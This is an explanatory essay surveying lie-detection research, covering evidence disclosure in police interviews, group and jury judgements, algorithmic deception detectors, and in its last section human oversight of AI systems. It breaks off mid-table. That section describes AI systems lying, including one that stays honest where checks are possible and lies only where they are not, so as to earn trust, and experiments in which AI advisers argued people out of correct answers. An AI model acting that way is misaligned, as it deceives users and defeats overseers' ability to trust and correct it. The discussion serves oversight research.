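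### Innocent suspects and doubtful evidence

A contradiction between a statement and the evidence shows that at least one of them is wrong, but not that the speaker lied. The passer-by may have forgotten the car's lights, or may deny touching the car because he is afraid of looking guilty. Sukumar and colleagues note that innocent people may also lie to protect the real culprit or hide a private matter, and can be mistaken about where they were. CREST's *When does inconsistency matter*, a guide from a British centre for security research, adds that some inconsistencies come from how memory normally works.

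Brennen and Magnussen point out in their review that innocent participants also contradict the evidence, and that a contradiction is therefore a reason to investigate further rather than an immediate sign of guilt. Elsewhere in the review, they go too far by concluding that a person is lying if their statement conflicts with other evidence or with something they said before.

If observers in the 2005 experiment correctly classified 23 of 34 lies and 14 of 26 truths, they would wrongly accuse about 46% of honest people. Among 1,000 suspects, including 100 liars, they would accuse about 68 liars and 415 honest people. About 14% of their accusations would be correct, hardly better than the 12% for an average judge watching ordinary statements.

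Gradual disclosure may be especially risky for innocent people. It can make suspects think the police have more evidence than they do, and an innocent suspect may start to see the situation as hopeless. Defence lawyers also told Sukumar and colleagues that unexpected evidence can unsettle clients and make them inconsistent. The questioning would then cause behaviour that the police take as a sign of lying.

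Researchers have not established how often this happens. Granhag and colleagues included innocent suspects, and stepwise disclosure still separated them well from guilty ones. But Oleszkiewicz and Watson could compare gradual disclosure with the other methods only for guilty suspects, and neither Tekin and colleagues nor Polman and colleagues tested innocent ones.

Innocent people may also differ in how much they are willing to tell the police. Wyler, Liebrenz and Oswald (2025), in *Do Black and White Innocent Mock Suspects Differ*, examined this in a scenario study with 209 people and a mock-crime study with 131. Black participants trusted the police less. Innocent Black suspects tended to be less forthcoming than innocent White suspects, but the main differences between the two groups were not statistically significant. Even so, they think it is too early to say that the technique works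 equally well for Black suspects.

The method also depends on the quality of the evidence. If the fingerprint in the stolen car belongs to someone else, an honest denial will look like a lie. Li and colleagues warn that incorrect or ambiguous evidence could even contribute to a false confession. Untrained interviewers in their study may have treated evidence that a suspect had left a backpack at the station as proof that the suspect had carried out the bombing, although both honest and lying suspects had left one there. Assessing the evidence beforehand is meant to prevent such mistakes, but it can't reveal every error.

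*Disclosing Evidence in Investigative Interviews* warns that overwhelming people with evidence at the start of an interview often leads to unreliable statements. Early disclosure can also make a false confession look convincing, because the suspect can repeat details they learned from the police. If the police hold some details back, they can test whether a person who confesses knows what happened.

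Many lawyers nevertheless want the police to disclose their evidence before the interview. They argue that they can't advise a client properly without knowing the case, and that withholding evidence gives the police an unfair advantage. Sukumar and colleagues describe a study in which defence lawyers read about a burglary case. Those who received the evidence beforehand tended to advise on the case itself, while those who would receive it only during the interview often advised silence or demanded disclosure.

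The technique doesn't work if suspects stay silent, since they then say nothing that could contradict the evidence. Most laboratory experiments avoid this problem by having suspects try to convince the interviewer of their innocence. Oleszkiewicz, Madfors and colleagues argue in *Proximity-Based Evidence Disclosure* that laboratory methods need adapting before the police use them, and draw on practical experience of homicide and robbery investigations to adapt them. Sukumar and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the police tell suspects and their lawyers beforehand what type of evidence they have and how good it is, but withhold a few critical details to test the suspect's account.

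## When judges confer or vote

Juries, hiring panels and teams of investigators judge honesty together. They can decide separately and count the verdicts, or discuss what they noticed before deciding. A vote combines only their conclusions, but discussion also lets them hear each other's reasons, which someone who receives a forwarded claim usually doesn't get.

### What a vote can add

Three judges reach a correct majority if at least two of them are right. If each is right with probability *p* and their errors are independent, the chance of this is

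*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

If three judges are each right 54% of the time and vote independently, the chance that all three are right is 0.157 and the chance that exactly two are right is 0.402. The majority is therefore right about 56% of the time, two percentage points more often than a single judge. A panel of 101 such judges would be right about 79% of the time.

*Getting it right* (Burdea and Woon, 2025) uses the Condorcet jury theorem to explain why groups might be expected to outperform individuals. If votes are independent and each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority is more accurate than one voter, and a large enough majority is almost always correct. If each voter is more likely to be wrong, the majority is less accurate than one voter. For example, three independent judges who are each right 46% of the time produce a correct majority 44% of the time.

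People who watch the same sender don't make independent errors, because they react to the same cues. An honest person who seems nervous will strike most of the panel as lying. Suppose judges are right 74% of the time on one half of the statements and 34% on the other, which still averages 54%. A majority of three is then right on about 83% of the first half and 27% of the second, or 55% overall. A panel of 101 would get nearly all of the first half right and nearly all of the second half wrong, for a score of about 50%, which is lower than a single judge's.

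Real statements vary widely in how often people judge them correctly. In *It's the deceiver, not the receiver*, 123 people judged the same senders and were right 45.4% of the time overall. Their accuracy ranged from 19% for the most misleading sender to 70% for the easiest, and with so many judges, that range is far too wide to be luck. Voting would have made the group more likely to be wrong about the misleading senders, because most judges misjudged them.

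In Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's news-video experiments, the share of judges who believed a truthful video was on average less than seven percentage points higher than the share who believed an invented one. Knowing how the whole crowd had voted would therefore have revealed little about which videos were true. For example, most judges rejected a truthful account of four plates of shells, and asking more judges would not have corrected the mistake.

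Voting works much better for judging news. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) had 1,128 Americans rate 207 articles from the headline and opening alone, while three professional fact-checkers researched the same articles in full. The average ratings of small, politically balanced groups of laypeople agreed with the fact-checkers' average about as well as the fact-checkers agreed with one another. Readers know different things about the news, so one person's knowledge can make up for another's mistake, whereas people judging a stranger's face all get much the same misleading impression.

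### Klein and Epley's experiments

Discussion might help judges where voting doesn't. Klein and Epley (2015), in *Group discussion improves lie detection*, compared individuals with groups of three in four experiments. In the first two, according to Quartz's *Research shows how you can tell if someone is lying*, participants watched ten videos of people making statements and decided whether each statement was true. The third used clips from the British television show *Golden Balls*, in which contestants had to judge whether others were lying, sometimes for prizes of up to £100,000. The fourth varied whether people discussed the videos before or after judging them alone.

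Groups were consistently more accurate than individuals, for white lies and for high-stakes lies. In the first experiment, groups were right 61.7% of the time and individuals 53.6%. Groups recognised 63.9% of lies, compared with 51.2% for individuals, but were only slightly better at recognising truths.

Klein and Epley then tested whether the gain came simply from having three opinions. They combined the judgements of three people who had not spoken to one another into "nominal" groups. According to Pacific Standard's *Lie Detection Takes a Village*, these groups were right 54.0% of the time in the first experiment, almost the same as individuals. Three judges with the same individual accuracy and independent errors would have reached about 55.4%. Shared errors would produce such a shortfall, but a difference this small could also be chance. Either way, combining opinions accounts for very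 little of the eight-point gain from discussion.

Groups caught more lies than individuals without getting worse at recognising truths, so greater suspicion alone doesn't explain their results. If half of the statements were lies, the figures imply that groups believed about 60% of truths and 36% of lies, while individuals believed 56% and 49%. Groups were therefore slightly less trusting overall but much better at telling truths from lies, with a d′ of about 0.60, compared with 0.18 for individuals.

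A third possibility was that each group had found its best lie detector and followed that person. The National Law Review reports that this didn't explain the result either, which is unsurprising because few people seem to have a special talent for detecting lies.

According to Scientific American's *Lie Detection Is a Team Sport*, groups do only a bit better than individuals at detecting dishonesty. Groups in the first experiment misjudged nearly two in five statements. If they judged 1,000 statements, 100 of them lies, they would accuse about 64 liars and 365 honest people. Only 15% of their accusations would be correct, compared with 11% for individuals in the same experiment.

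### Whether the result holds up

*Structured Groups Make More Accurate Veracity Judgments Than Individuals*, by Hamlin, Bolger and colleagues, reviews other studies of lies, which give mixed results. Mark Frank and others had already found the same pattern in 2004, with groups better than individuals at recognising lies but not truths. Their participants watched ten students give opinions on the death penalty or smoking in public, and some of the participants then deliberated in groups of six. In a later study by McHaney and colleagues, groups whose members already worked together were more accurate than individuals.

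Culhane and colleagues found that pairs did no better than individuals. Park, Levine and colleagues (2002), in *Group and individual accuracy in deception detection*, tested 129 people and found that groups of three to six were not significantly more accurate than individuals. But the study used only two senders, so it is weak evidence against a general benefit of judging in groups.

Hamlin and colleagues tested a simpler alternative to a meeting. They had 250 people read 16 descriptions of holidays, half of them invented, and judge whether each was true. Most participants then saw the verdicts and written reasons of 1, 5, 9 or 13 earlier participants before giving a final answer. A control group saw a short summary of the description instead.

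People who saw others' reasons became slightly more accurate, going from 63.6% to 67.9% with 13 advisers and from 65.3% to 66.3% with one. The number of advisers made no statistically significant difference. The difference between the one-adviser group and the control group narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051), and Hamlin and colleagues say that part of the improvement may therefore come from having a second chance to answer. However, the control group's accuracy fell from 61.1% to 58.4%, which doesn't fit that explanation well.

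Participants made little use of the advice. If each adviser had been right 60% of the time and their errors had been independent, someone who always followed the majority of 13 would have scored 77%. Yet people were no more likely to change their minds when more advisers disagreed with them. The test also favoured groups, because Hamlin and colleagues had chosen descriptions that about 60% of earlier readers judged correctly. They left out the lies that fool most people, which are the most likely to mislead a group.

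*Thinking together* (Carbone, Marcatto and Ferrante, 2026) tested whether groups do better only because discussion makes people think for longer. In the study, 111 students rated two true and two false news stories on a six-point scale. They then discussed some of the stories in groups of three and wrote down their own arguments about the others. For false stories, average accuracy rose from 3.84 to 4.35 after discussion and from 3.88 to 4.08 after writing alone, but the second change was not significant.

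The students did not get better at recognising true stories, such as one about a Canadian company selling Nutella with marijuana in it. Their accuracy on these fell from 3.30 to 3.15, though that could be chance. Some of their improvement on false stories may therefore have come from growing scepticism about all four stories. The result is also much less secure than Klein and Epley's because it rests on only two false stories, both about health risks.

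### When talking makes a group worse

Burdea and Woon compared group voting with and without prior discussion. Their 250 student participants judged whether statements about political and general facts, and claims by politicians, were true. Each group of five decided by majority vote, and every member earned $1 if the group was right. In some sessions the members voted without communicating, while in others they could first exchange text messages for up to three minutes.

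Burdea and Woon classed a statement as easy if more than 60% of people leaned towards the right answer beforehand, and as hard if fewer than 40% did. The table gives the percentage of correct votes and correct group decisions.

| | Individual votes, no chat | Group decisions, no chat | Individual votes, after chat | Group decisions, after chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy statements | 77% | 92% | 81% | 83% |
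| Medium statements | 52% | 52% | 57% | 56% |
| Hard statements | 33% | 22% | 44% | 44% |
| All statements | 52% | 53% | 60% | 60% |

When group members voted without chatting, the results closely followed the jury theorem. Five independent voters who are each right 77% of the time should produce a correct majority 92% of the time, and they did. On hard statements, voting lowered accuracy from 33% for individuals to 22% for groups.

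Chat made individual votes more accurate at every level of difficulty, but it nearly eliminated the benefit of taking a majority vote. If five people vote independently and each is right 81% of the time, the majority should be right 95% of the time. In these groups it was right 83% of the time, because members mostly voted the same way after talking. Compared with independent voting, chat made the majority more accurate on hard statements, where independent voters mostly made the same mistake, and less accurate on easy ones.

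Whether a group should vote or talk therefore depends on how often its members are right before they confer. Separate votes protect the group from a persuasive member who is wrong, provided most people can judge the claim correctly. If most people are mistaken, a vote confirms the mistake, while discussion offers some chance of correcting it. This may help explain why Klein and Epley's groups outperformed individuals mainly on lies, which individuals found harder to judge than truths. But nobody judging a real suspect knows in advance whether the case would fool most people.

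### Pooling what only one person knows

Discussion can correct a shared mistake only if someone has a reason to doubt it and says so, which often doesn't happen. *Dynamical networks of influence in small group discussions* describes the hidden-profile effect, in which group members don't share important information that only they hold and talk mostly about what most of them already know.

Suppose three colleagues hear a man say that he spent Tuesday at a museum. All three notice that he hesitates, and one also knows that the museum is closed on Tuesdays. They may spend most of the discussion on the hesitation, because each of them can confirm it. They all saw the same hesitation, though, so it is still one piece of weak evidence. The closing day could settle the matter, but only if the person who knows about it tells the others.

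*The potential for effective reasoning guides children’s preference for small group discussion* cites research showing that a lone group member can sometimes persuade a mistaken majority, but only if the members share a way of showing that an answer is right or wrong. The strength of the argument then predicts whether the majority will change its mind, and the speaker's confidence doesn't. A group judging whether someone lied can check a claim about a museum's opening hours, but it can't prove that a pause meant the person was lying.

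Pooling should therefore help most when members have different background knowledge or have seen different evidence, and when others can check what they say. Investigators who have each interviewed a different witness, for example, have different evidence to share. Strangers watching the same short video have mostly the same evidence, although they may notice different details. This overlap may be why Klein and Epley's gain was modest. Burdea and Woon's participants used the chat to share related facts and raise doubts, especially about difficult statements.

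How a group organises its discussion may also matter. Carbone and colleagues had each student present an argument in turn before open discussion. Hamlin and colleagues collected written reasons from people who never met. Both methods bring out views that a member might otherwise keep quiet, but neither team compared its method with ordinary conversation.

### Confidence after discussion

People tend to feel more confident after discussing a question. In Frank's experiment, those who had deliberated in groups were more confident in their abilities afterwards, although they were no better than individuals at recognising truths. *Reasoning on conflicting information* also reports higher confidence after group deliberation on a set of logical tasks, but accuracy rose too, so at least some of the extra confidence was justified. Neither result shows that discussion raises confidence more than accuracy,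 which would require measuring both on the same scale.

Burdea and Woon measured belief as a probability and found that seeing how others voted can make people slightly surer of a wrong answer. Before the group stage, participants gave the correct answer to hard statements an average probability of 39%. This fell to 36% after they saw their group's votes without any chat, but rose from 39% to 43% in the sessions with chat.

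Agreement about a lie justifies much less confidence than people may suppose. Suppose half of the statements are lies and three unbiased judges, each right 54% of the time, independently reach the same verdict. The odds that they are right are

(0.54 ÷ 0.46)³ = 1.62

If three judges who are each right 54% of the time independently reach the same verdict, the probability that they are right is 62%. That is lower than the confidence of about 65% that judges in Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's study reported in verdicts they had reached alone. If two of the three followed the first to speak, the probability remains 54%. Someone who hears only that the panel was unanimous can't tell whether its members judged independently, unless the members wrote down their verdicts before talking.

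## When a machine flags a lie

People who watch the same stranger share the same weak evidence, so adding judges helps little. A computer can measure many features of a statement and weight each by how well it predicted lying in the past. Even if its predictions are more accurate than human judgement, they help only if people are willing to use them.

Suppose a machine is right about 69% of statements and a judge about 54%, their errors are independent, neither leans towards "truth" or "lie", and half of the statements are lies. When the two disagree, the chance that the machine is right is

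(0.69 × 0.46) ÷ (0.69 × 0.46 + 0.31 × 0.54) = 0.65

A judge who always follows the machine is right 69% of the time, while one who overrules it whenever they disagree stays at 54%. Overruling it makes sense only when the judge has unusually good evidence about a particular statement. But people who think they are right about 65% of the time, as the judges of the news videos did, will see little reason to prefer the machine.

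### Predicting who will steal

In *Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback*, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2025) studied the final round of *Golden Balls*, the game show that Klein and Epley also used. Two contestants talk for about 20 seconds, then each secretly chooses to split or steal a prize that averages over £13,000. If both split, they share it. If only one steals, that contestant takes it all, and if both steal, neither gets anything. Contestants almost always say they will split, but 46% steal.

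The researchers had footage of 430 contestants. They used software to measure each contestant's facial expressions, gaze and voice. They also included how much the contestant said, how positive the words were and whether they included an explicit promise, along with age, sex and the size of the prize. They trained an algorithm on 302 randomly chosen contestants and tested it on the other 128.

The algorithm predicted 65.6% of the choices correctly, compared with 53.5% for the 615 people who watched the clips. Always answering "split" would have worked about as well as human judgement, since 54% of contestants split. With only 128 test cases, the algorithm's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 74%. UC San Diego's press release, *How AI Can Help Stop the Spread of Misinformation*, gave 74% for the algorithm and 51–53% for people, but it came out before the paper, so the published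 figures are the ones to use.

These are predictions of what contestants did, which is not quite the same as detecting lies. A contestant who sincerely promises to split and later changes their mind has not lied, although "steal" would be the correct prediction. Age and prize size were also among the algorithm's most important predictors. Contestants above the median age were about 30% less likely to steal, and an algorithm can use that difference to predict stealing without detecting any sign of deceit.

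### Flags before and after the video

In a second experiment, 597 people watched the same 20 videos. Some saw an algorithm's flags on four of them, two marking a contestant as very likely to steal and two as very likely to split. Three of the four flags were correct, but the researchers didn't tell participants how accurate the algorithm was. One group saw each flag before the video, and another saw it afterwards, just before making a prediction.

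| | No flags | Flag before video | Flag after video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of stealing, "likely to split" videos | 37% | 27% | 36% |
| Estimated chance of stealing, "likely to steal" videos | 44% | 65% | 53% |
| Correct predictions, "likely to split" videos | 63% | 67% | 63% |
| Correct predictions, "likely to steal" videos | 41% | 61% | 47% |

Early flags changed people's estimates much more than late ones. Averaged over both kinds of flagged video, accuracy was 52% without flags, 64% with early flags and 55% with late ones. The early group also did about three points better on videos without flags, apparently by chance, so early flags probably added about nine points. Anyone who always followed the flags would have been right 75% of the time.

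Serra-Garcia and Gneezy attribute the difference to confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new information as support for existing beliefs. Someone who sees the flag first can look for signs that fit it, while someone who has already formed an opinion compares the flag with that opinion. When explaining their judgements, 40% of the late group said they relied only on their own beliefs, compared with 17% of the early group. The two groups spent about as long on each video, so the early group doesn't seem to have used the flags to save effort.

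Both groups also underrated the algorithm. They estimated that about 60% of its flags were correct, but its extreme predictions were right 79% of the time for splitting and 64% for stealing. People in the late group put their own accuracy at 61%, so by their estimates they had no reason to defer to it.

Showing a flag early is therefore a good idea if the algorithm is accurate, but it probably makes wrong flags more persuasive too. It also means the viewer's opinion is no longer an independent check on the flag.

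### What happens when people can overrule the machine

Kleinberg and Verschuere (2020), in *How human judgment impairs automated deception detection performance*, found that letting people freely overrule a classifier removed nearly all of its advantage over them. They collected 1,640 written statements about genuine or invented plans for the coming week and trained a classifier on most of them. It classified 69% of the rest correctly. They then had 586 people rate those remaining statements on a scale from certainly truthful to certainly deceptive. About three people rated each statement in each condition.

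People were right 50% of the time without help, and 51% of the time when the slider started at the classifier's verdict and they could move it anywhere. The classifier alone correctly identified 76% of lies and 60% of truths, a d′ of about 0.96. After people adjusted its verdicts, 25% of lies and 76% of truths were correctly identified, a d′ of about 0.03. Their final verdicts matched the classifier's less than half the time, about as often as the verdicts of people who had never seen its output.

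A third group could move the slider by only ten points in either direction, and scored 67%. The limit stopped people from reversing most of the classifier's verdicts, so this score is little evidence of good teamwork. People did not help with difficult cases either. Where the classifier put the probability of lying between 40% and 60%, accuracy was 62% for the classifier alone and 55% when people could overrule it.

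Serra-Garcia and Gneezy count this as advice that came too late, after people had read the statement. But the slider was already set to the classifier's verdict when people went to move it, so it is unclear how many had made up their minds before seeing the verdict.

People may also use a machine differently if they have asked for its help. In *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier on statements about weekend plans and had 2,040 people each judge one statement. The judges knew that half of the statements were lies and that an accusation could cost the statement's author a bonus. They earned 50p for a correct verdict. The classifier was right 66.9% of the time, and judges without it were right 46.5%.

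Unaided judges accused only 19% of authors. When everyone saw the classifier's verdict, judges followed 87% of its "truth" verdicts but only 40% of its "lie" verdicts. In another condition, judges could buy the verdict for 5p. The 31% who did followed 94% of "truth" verdicts and 85% of "lie" verdicts.

Paying for a verdict may not make people more willing to accuse. Suppose that 31% of the judges who were shown the verdict automatically would have bought it, and that they made an accusation after 85% of "lie" verdicts. To produce the overall rate of 40%, the other judges must have made an accusation after about 20% of "lie" verdicts, which is almost exactly how often judges accused people without a machine. The results are therefore consistent with a minority of judges trusting the classifier and the rest ignoring it.

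Most judges would have profited from buying the algorithm's verdict. It cost 5p and was worth an extra 10p on average, because it was about 20 percentage points more accurate than they were. They had also been told in the instructions that the algorithm outperformed people.

The table compares the percentage of correct verdicts in these experiments. For *Golden Balls*, it includes only the flagged videos.

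| | People alone | Machine alone | People with machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kleinberg and Verschuere, free to overrule | 50% | 69% | 51% |
| Kleinberg and Verschuere, small changes only | 50% | 69% | 67% |
| von Schenk and colleagues, verdict for sale | 46% | 67% | 51% |
| von Schenk and colleagues, verdict shown to all | 46% | 67% | 56% |
| Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, flag after video | 52% | 75% | 55% |
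| Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, flag before video | 52% | 75% | 64% |

People never did better than the machine alone, and they came closest to it when they had the least freedom to change its verdicts.

### Why people resist accusations

People may resist the machine's verdicts because they don't know how accurate it is. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) told 373 participants the accuracy of what they took to be a lie-detection algorithm. Each participant judged ten accounts of events such as operations and car accidents, alongside the algorithm's verdicts, each with a confidence level. The researchers had made up the verdicts so that either 54% or 89% were correct.

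Participants with the better model scored 0.76, while the model alone scored 0.90. With the weaker model, participants scored 0.57, not significantly different from the model's 0.54. These scores are areas under the curve (AUC), a measure of discrimination, not percentages of correct verdicts, although the paper's discussion calls them accuracy. An AUC of 0.76 means that a randomly chosen true account has a 76% chance of getting a higher honesty rating than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5. If the ratings followed the bell curves assumed for d′, 0.76 would correspond to about 69% correct.

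Participants were especially reluctant to accept accusations, even from the better model, which they knew was 89% accurate. On a scale from 0 (certainly a lie) to 100 (certainly true), that model's "lie" verdicts averaged about 25, but participants rated the same accounts about 42 on average, close to undecided. They largely accepted its "truth" verdicts, which averaged about 75, and gave those accounts an average rating of about 72.

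Participants also departed furthest from the most confident accusations. Loconte and colleagues had predicted the opposite for the better model, and they interpret the result as an aversion to high confidence. But much of the effect could come from the scale. Someone who ignored the model and rated every account 55 would be 50 points away from a very confident accusation of 5, but only 10 points away from a hesitant one of 45. Participants did lose accuracy by resisting the accusations, but they had no reason to trust the confident ones more. The researchers had assigned the confidence levels at random, so confident verdicts were no more likely to be correct than hesitant ones.

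People departed from the model's verdicts partly because they overrated their own ability. Participants compared themselves with the model on a ten-point scale, with higher scores favouring themselves. Even those with the 89% model gave an average of 5.95, slightly in their own favour. People who rated themselves more highly departed further from the model's verdicts, but the correlation was only 0.34, and they rated themselves after the task, so they may have been justifying what they had just done. A high opinion of oneself also does not explain why people resisted accusations more than verdicts of honesty.

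Truth-default theory explains that difference better, because people who presume honesty need a strong reason to abandon it, and a number on a slider doesn't give them one. Loconte and colleagues also suggest that people worry about the social consequences of falsely calling someone a liar. That may matter in real disputes, but their participants had no reason to think anyone would suffer from an accusation. Judges also resisted making accusations in von Schenk and colleagues' experiment, where an accusation could cost the author money, but that result fits either explanation. An experiment that varied the harm to the accused and nothing else could distinguish between them.

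### How far to trust the detector

The case for following a machine depends on how accurate it is on the statements being judged, and tests on familiar data can exaggerate that accuracy. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, combined results for 3,653 text-based detectors and estimated an average accuracy of 74.4% on equal numbers of truths and lies. Of the larger set of 6,136 detectors they reviewed, only 24% had been tested on a separate dataset. Expected accuracy was almost five percentage points lower on new data. In some studies it fell to chance, as when a model trained to recognise false opinions failed to recognise false intentions.

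Some detectors may have learned to detect something other than lying. About 42% of the reports studied fake reviews. In the most widely reused collection, the genuine hotel reviews came from TripAdvisor, while paid online workers wrote the fake ones. A model can separate the two by picking up signs that the writer visited the hotel, or by the style of each group of writers. That would help find more fake reviews of the same kind, but it wouldn't help judge whether a suspect's alibi is true.

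Detectors also adapt poorly when one kind of statement is rare. If 90% of the statements in a dataset are of one kind, the meta-analysis predicts an accuracy of 83.6%, which is lower than the 90% a detector would get by always choosing that kind.

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, have not removed these problems. They did about one percentage point worse than simpler statistical models in the meta-analysis, possibly because researchers mostly asked them for a verdict without training them for the task. The meta-analysis only includes studies found in a March 2025 search, so it doesn't cover the newest models.

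In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) tested more recent language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, alongside the older GPT-4o and Llama 3. They told each model to follow one of seven theories of deception, and sometimes also gave it relevant passages from the theory's main publications. Across 39,200 verdicts on 700 statements, the models were right 54.6% of the time, almost exactly the human average. Including the passages made no difference to accuracy.

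The choice of theory hardly affected accuracy, which ranged from 51% to 59%, but it had a large effect on response bias, meaning how readily the models called a statement a lie. Models instructed to follow truth-default theory judged 88% of statements to be true. Those instructed to follow the verifiability approach, which holds that liars avoid details others could check, judged only 32% to be true.

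The lean can also change with the kind of statement. Neuroscience News' *AI Can Spot Lies, But Not as Well as Humans Can* describes 12 earlier experiments by Markowitz and Levine with Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older Google model. In one, the model correctly classified 85.8% of lies but only 19.5% of truths. It caught most of the lies because it called most statements lies, and its d′ was only about 0.2, much the same as for people in ordinary lie detection. When it judged statements about friends, it leaned the other way and called 72% of them true. On interviews about cheating where people score over 70%, its accuracy fell to 15.9% once the share of lies was realistic, because it accused so many honest people.

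Language models have done better on some material. Markowitz and Levine cite a study by Miah and colleagues (2025) in which models were nearly 80% accurate on transcripts of court testimony, but only slightly better than chance on hotel reviews and opinions about friends. Researchers generally infer who lied in such testimony from the court's decision, so a high score may partly reflect agreement with the court. A model's overall accuracy therefore means little without the prompt, the type of statement and the separate rates for truths and lies.

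### When overruling the machine helps

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, cited by Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, found that combining people with AI tends to help when people are better at the task and to harm when the AI is better. The AI is usually better at judging strangers' honesty from their words or manner, so an impression that someone "seems honest" is a poor reason to reject the verdict of a well-tested detector.

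Knowing a relevant fact is a much better reason to overrule a detector than having an impression that it is wrong. Kleinberg and Verschuere give the example of a traveller who describes taking the London Underground from Stansted Airport, which the Underground doesn't serve. Someone who knows London could spot the mistake, while a program that counts types of words would miss it. The judges in their experiment had little chance to use such knowledge, because they were reading about the private plans of strangers. The experiment therefore shows that unaided impressions make a detector worse, but it doesn't rule out that people who know the case or can check it would help.

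People should also be more sceptical when the detector is used on unfamiliar material, or when lies are rare. Suppose a machine with 89% accuracy for both truths and lies classifies 1,000 statements, of which 100 are lies. It will flag 89 lies and 99 truths, so fewer than half of the statements it flags will be lies, while about 99% of those it labels true will be true. With the weaker classifier that von Schenk and colleagues built, which wrongly flagged 47% of truths, only about 16% of the flagged statements would be lies. Accepting "truth" verdicts more readily than "lie" verdicts made people less accurate in the laboratory, but it would often be sensible elsewhere, provided people check flagged statements before dismissing them.

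## Judging what an AI system says

Research on lie detection seems to support a pessimistic argument about whether people can oversee AI systems by judging what those systems tell them:

1. People can barely tell lies from truths.
2. People who oversee AI systems must judge what those systems say in the same way.
3. Oversight that relies on human judgement will therefore fail.

The first premise holds in the situation researchers have mostly studied, where a judge hears a short statement from a stranger and can't check it. The argument therefore depends on how closely someone overseeing an AI system resembles that judge.

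### How overseers differ from laboratory judges

An AI system that communicates in text has no face or voice to read, but judges in the studies Bond and DePaulo collected did about as well with a transcript as with a recording. Losing the weak cues in the words themselves may matter more than losing the face and voice. Human liars tend to give less detail than people telling the truth, but a language model can write a detailed and orderly account of something false as easily as of something true.

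Fluent answers may sway readers. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), people evaluated several chatbots' answers over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on how well formed an answer looked and let wrong answers pass.

People may judge an argument a little better when they know an AI system wrote it than when they know a person did. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, asked 505 people to rate the logic of 32 comments on news stories. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as an appeal to tradition. Everyone read the same comments, but the label naming the author varied. On a five-point scale, fallacious comments averaged 3.35 when labelled as human-written, 2.53 when labelled as AI-written and 2.40 with no label. Sound comments averaged about 3.8, whatever the label. Compared with no label,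 the human label made readers more lenient towards fallacious comments, and the AI label did not make them stricter.

The overseer's main advantage is being able to check what the system says as well as read it. They can open a cited source, run a program, or ask the same question again in a new conversation that carries nothing over from the first. Similar checks greatly improved judges' verdicts in Masip and colleagues' experiments, where the judges compared two interviews with the same suspect or consulted a list of correct answers.

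Overseers can also keep records. Suppose a system lies in 10% of its statements and somebody thoroughly checks 30 of them, chosen at random. The chance of catching at least one lie is

1 − 0.9³⁰ = 0.96

This works however convincing the lies sound, as long as the checks are reliable and the system can't tell which statements somebody will check.

Some statements still can't be checked. A system with a standing instruction to mislead may give the same false answer every time, so repeating the question may not reveal that it is false. No one can look up why a system chose one course of action over another, either. Someone who has only the system's word for its reasons is in much the same position as someone judging whether a stranger is describing their own opinions truthfully.

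People can misjudge how confident to be even when they have evidence to consult. In an early study, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people who saw retrieved sources or a model's explanations reported average confidence above 60% in the judgements they got wrong.

### Four experiments with an unreliable adviser

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) examines whether people learn from an AI system's record. Participants in its four experiments first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence. In one question, they had to imagine the Earth shrunk to the size of a billiard ball and say which of the two would be smoother. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser by text message, for up to five minutes each, and answered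 again.

The researchers told the adviser which answer to argue for, much as in the consultancy tests in the next section. Depending on the group, the adviser argued for the right answer on all of the first four questions, on two of them or on none. On the fifth, it always argued against the participant's original answer. Participants knew that the adviser might be wrong, but they were not supposed to look anything up.

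In Experiment 1, 123 students talked to GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since withdrawn, and saw the correct answer after each conversation. The last question was one they had been unsure about, with an average confidence of 21%. GPT-4.5 persuaded them on that question 95% of the time if it had always been right until then, 80% if it had been right half the time, and 61% if it had always been wrong.

The students had learned something from the adviser's record, but less than it justified. On a question with two answers, an adviser that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because the listener can choose the opposite answer. A student who had noticed the pattern and expected it to continue would never have followed the advice.

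However, the 61% is less striking given that Jones and colleagues put the rate expected by chance at about 40%, since people who are unsure may switch answers anyway. Participants had also begun to resist the always-wrong adviser on the earlier questions, where they felt surer of their own answers. When it disagreed with them, it persuaded them 56% of the time in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth. They seem to have gone back to following its advice when they had little opinion of their own.

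In Experiment 2, 128 other students followed the same procedure but never saw the correct answers. The adviser's record then made no difference. An adviser that had always been right won 90% of final conversations, and one that had always been wrong won 89%.

Experiment 3 was a harder test of the adviser's persuasiveness. The last question was now the one that each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and GPT-4.5 always argued for the wrong answer. The researchers randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. Some students had a conversation, while others saw only a one-line message stating the "correct" answer.

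Without feedback, the adviser talked 48% of participants out of their correct answer when its earlier advice had always been wrong, and 38% when it had always been right. This difference was not statistically significant, so it doesn't show that people prefer bad advisers. But both figures are far above the about 3% expected by chance. Conversation clearly added to the adviser's influence, since the one-line message succeeded less than 20% of the time without feedback.

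With feedback, the always-wrong adviser succeeded 21% of the time and the always-right one 67%. Feedback protected people from an adviser with a bad record but left them more exposed to one with a good record. This is a serious problem for oversight, because an AI system that answered honestly whenever someone could check, and lied only when nobody could, would build the kind of record that made people give up correct answers.

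Experiment 4 compared OpenAI's GPT-5 with human advisers. The 263 participants who received advice were adults recruited online, and all got feedback. Participants agreed with GPT-5 in 83% of all conversations and with the human advisers in 65%. The table gives the percentage of final conversations in which participants adopted the adviser's answer.

| | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
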